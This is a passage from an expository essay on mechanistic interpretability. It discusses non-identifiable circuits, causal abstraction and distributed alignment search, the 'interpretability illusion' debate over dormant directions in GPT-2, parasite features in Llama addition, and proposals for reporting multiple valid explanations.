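Méloux and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, training a network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It had two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. They couldn't enumerate the subnetworks of the wide layers, so they searched only the narrow end of the network and found 3,209 subnetworks that reproduced its answers. Joining any of these to the complete wide part gives a valid subnetwork of the whole, so the whole network has at least 3,209. Many of them may differ very little, because one valid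 subnetwork can contain another. Méloux and colleagues report no gate readings or placements for this network.

More recent work finds the same problem in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of units in pretrained models from three families and finds that different groups can each be enough to produce an answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that subnetworks with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible subnetworks grows so quickly with a model's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer.

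### Maps that do part of the computing

Distributed alignment search rotates a layer's activity to look for a value, but a map more flexible than a rotation can perform part of the computation itself.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of true-or-false inputs. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One system computes L ("the left pair matches") and R ("the right pair matches") and compares them. Another computes L and the answer but never R. A map can still recover R from the second system, because R is true exactly when L and the answer have the same value.

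Suppose only the left pair matches in the base input and only the right pair matches in the source, so both answers are "no". To insert the source's value of R into the base, the map must make L and the answer equal. L is 1, so the map sets the answer to 1 and the system outputs "yes", as the algorithm with L and R predicts. The system passes the swap test, but the map made the comparison that produced R.

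Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, such a trick is nearly always available. If a network solves a task, then any algorithm for that task passes the swap test under some map, given four further conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital pictures can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer.
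4. The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly speaking, each pattern of activity then identifies its input, so a map can work like a lookup table and pair every swap with activity that gives the predicted answer.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps on real networks. On the hierarchical equality task, a map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where chance is about 50%. They then used a task that involves completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". Flexible maps aligned untrained language models almost perfectly with an algorithm for this task, even though the models couldn't do the task.

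These maps scored low when the training and test sentences had no names in common, so the maps had probably learned something about particular names. Linear maps gave more sensible results, with scores that rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the information linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting. They call the problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A linear map may miss values that a network stores in another form, but a map flexible enough to find them may also find values that the network doesn't store.

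### Dormant pathways

Even linear maps may create the value they are supposed to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that just copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units have the activities x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. The table shows what happens when x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source:

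| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with h₃ swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with the direction h₁ + h₂ swapped | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 and divides the increase equally between the two units. It works as well as the swap on h₃, even though the sum differs between the inputs only because of h₁, which the network never uses. The swap affects the output by changing h₂, which otherwise never varies.

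Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to carry the order of the two names. Swapping it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in such a layer have no effect on its output, so the learned direction could easily include disconnected activity. When they removed the disconnected part, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Earlier research had linked a direction in the model's main stream of activity to this task. In the same test, the effect of that direction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

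In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal in the toy network. When they remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion too.

But this result depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for a swap requires, gives an output of 5 for both h₃ and h₁ + h₂. With either method, the test does not single out h₁ + h₂ as the illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions.

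The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues note that the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so one part can matter even if swapping it doesn't reverse the answer. Both positions are compatible with the feed-forward layer as a whole contributing little to this task.

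*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a way to check such results. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when a layer's activity is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. By this approximation, if one direction in the GPT-2 layer has an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer has an effect of −8%, the rest of the layer must have an effect of about −55 percentage points. Across fourteen language models, they found that training a direction to make the desired answer as likely as possible often gave it a larger effect than the whole state had. Training it to match the full effect of changing the input removed most of the excess.

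Scoring higher than the whole layer therefore doesn't by itself make a learned direction a better account of the network. Even in Makelov and colleagues' successful example, the direction scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state at the same place.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that the problem can occur without dormant activity. A linear map can join a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output, even if the model normally uses both. They trained such a map on Llama-3.1-8B to find whether the ones digits in a two-digit addition add up to more than 9, the Boolean value that determines whether to carry a 1. Rotations had failed to find this value. The new map added only a linear adjustment of two coordinates to a rotation, and swaps then changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing those two dimensions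 lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

*Parasite Features* acknowledges that backup components could have hidden some of the damage. But the geometry is also evidence against the model using the carry value, because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The two directions could line up for a value that the authors believe a model does use, which is whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

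### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply to non-identifiability is that an explanation may be good enough without being unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues make this point and read part of Wu and colleagues' defence this way. In the XOR case, all the valid subnetworks give the same answers to the four possible inputs, so any of them will do for predicting those answers. But reading P as NAND and reading it as NOR lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes P, and at most one can be right. The reply therefore works for explanations that agree about every change anyone intends to make, which is a stricter standard than reproducing the network's answers.

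Geiger, Harding and Icard take a related view. They defend agreement under interventions as the right account of implementing an algorithm, but argue that questions about representation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This is a good response to the maps that failed on new names, but it helps less with XOR, which has only four inputs and so leaves none to test generalisation on.

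Méloux and colleagues also suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. This could help with the second XOR network, where the formula "at least one, and not both" passes every swap with P carrying "at least one" and Q carrying "not both", and also passes with R in place of P. Swapping R alone therefore changes the answer, so an explanation that mentions only P and Q leaves out a unit that matters. Likewise, an explanation that mentions only R and Q leaves out P. A strict test would reject both explanations and require an account of P and R together. That account would also have to explain why P has three levels of activity if it carries a value with only two.

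Requiring each intermediate value to have its own separate part of the network also excludes the map that recovered R from L and the answer, since both values would need L. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't establish where each value is represented. But researchers who insist that these parts be groups of units will also reject the rotated network for "a and b", which did use both values. If they allow rotations, they have to decide again which maps to permit.

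Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor the number of unused connections singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they see no good reason to discard a very different explanation just because it needs one more unit.

They think it is more promising to combine several kinds of evidence, as Vilas and colleagues recommend, following neuroscience. In the second XOR network, gate readings alone couldn't determine whether P was NAND or NOR, but swaps favoured NOR. In Llama, the ablation made a successful swap of the carry value look much less convincing. But the criteria have to be able to fail independently, so testing the same trained direction on more pairs of similar inputs would add little.

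Recent papers recommend reporting the ambiguity as well as reducing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the field's failures to non-identifiability and recommends showing all the explanations that fit rather than an arbitrary one. *Position* (2026) proposes that any paper with a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and state what would change if they were false. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable analysis choices and concludes that evidence from circuits doesn't hold up when those choices change. For the XOR network, following this advice would mean publishing all four formulas and their 12 placements. Readers could then see that these explanations agree about Q and disagree mainly about whether P or R carries the OR.
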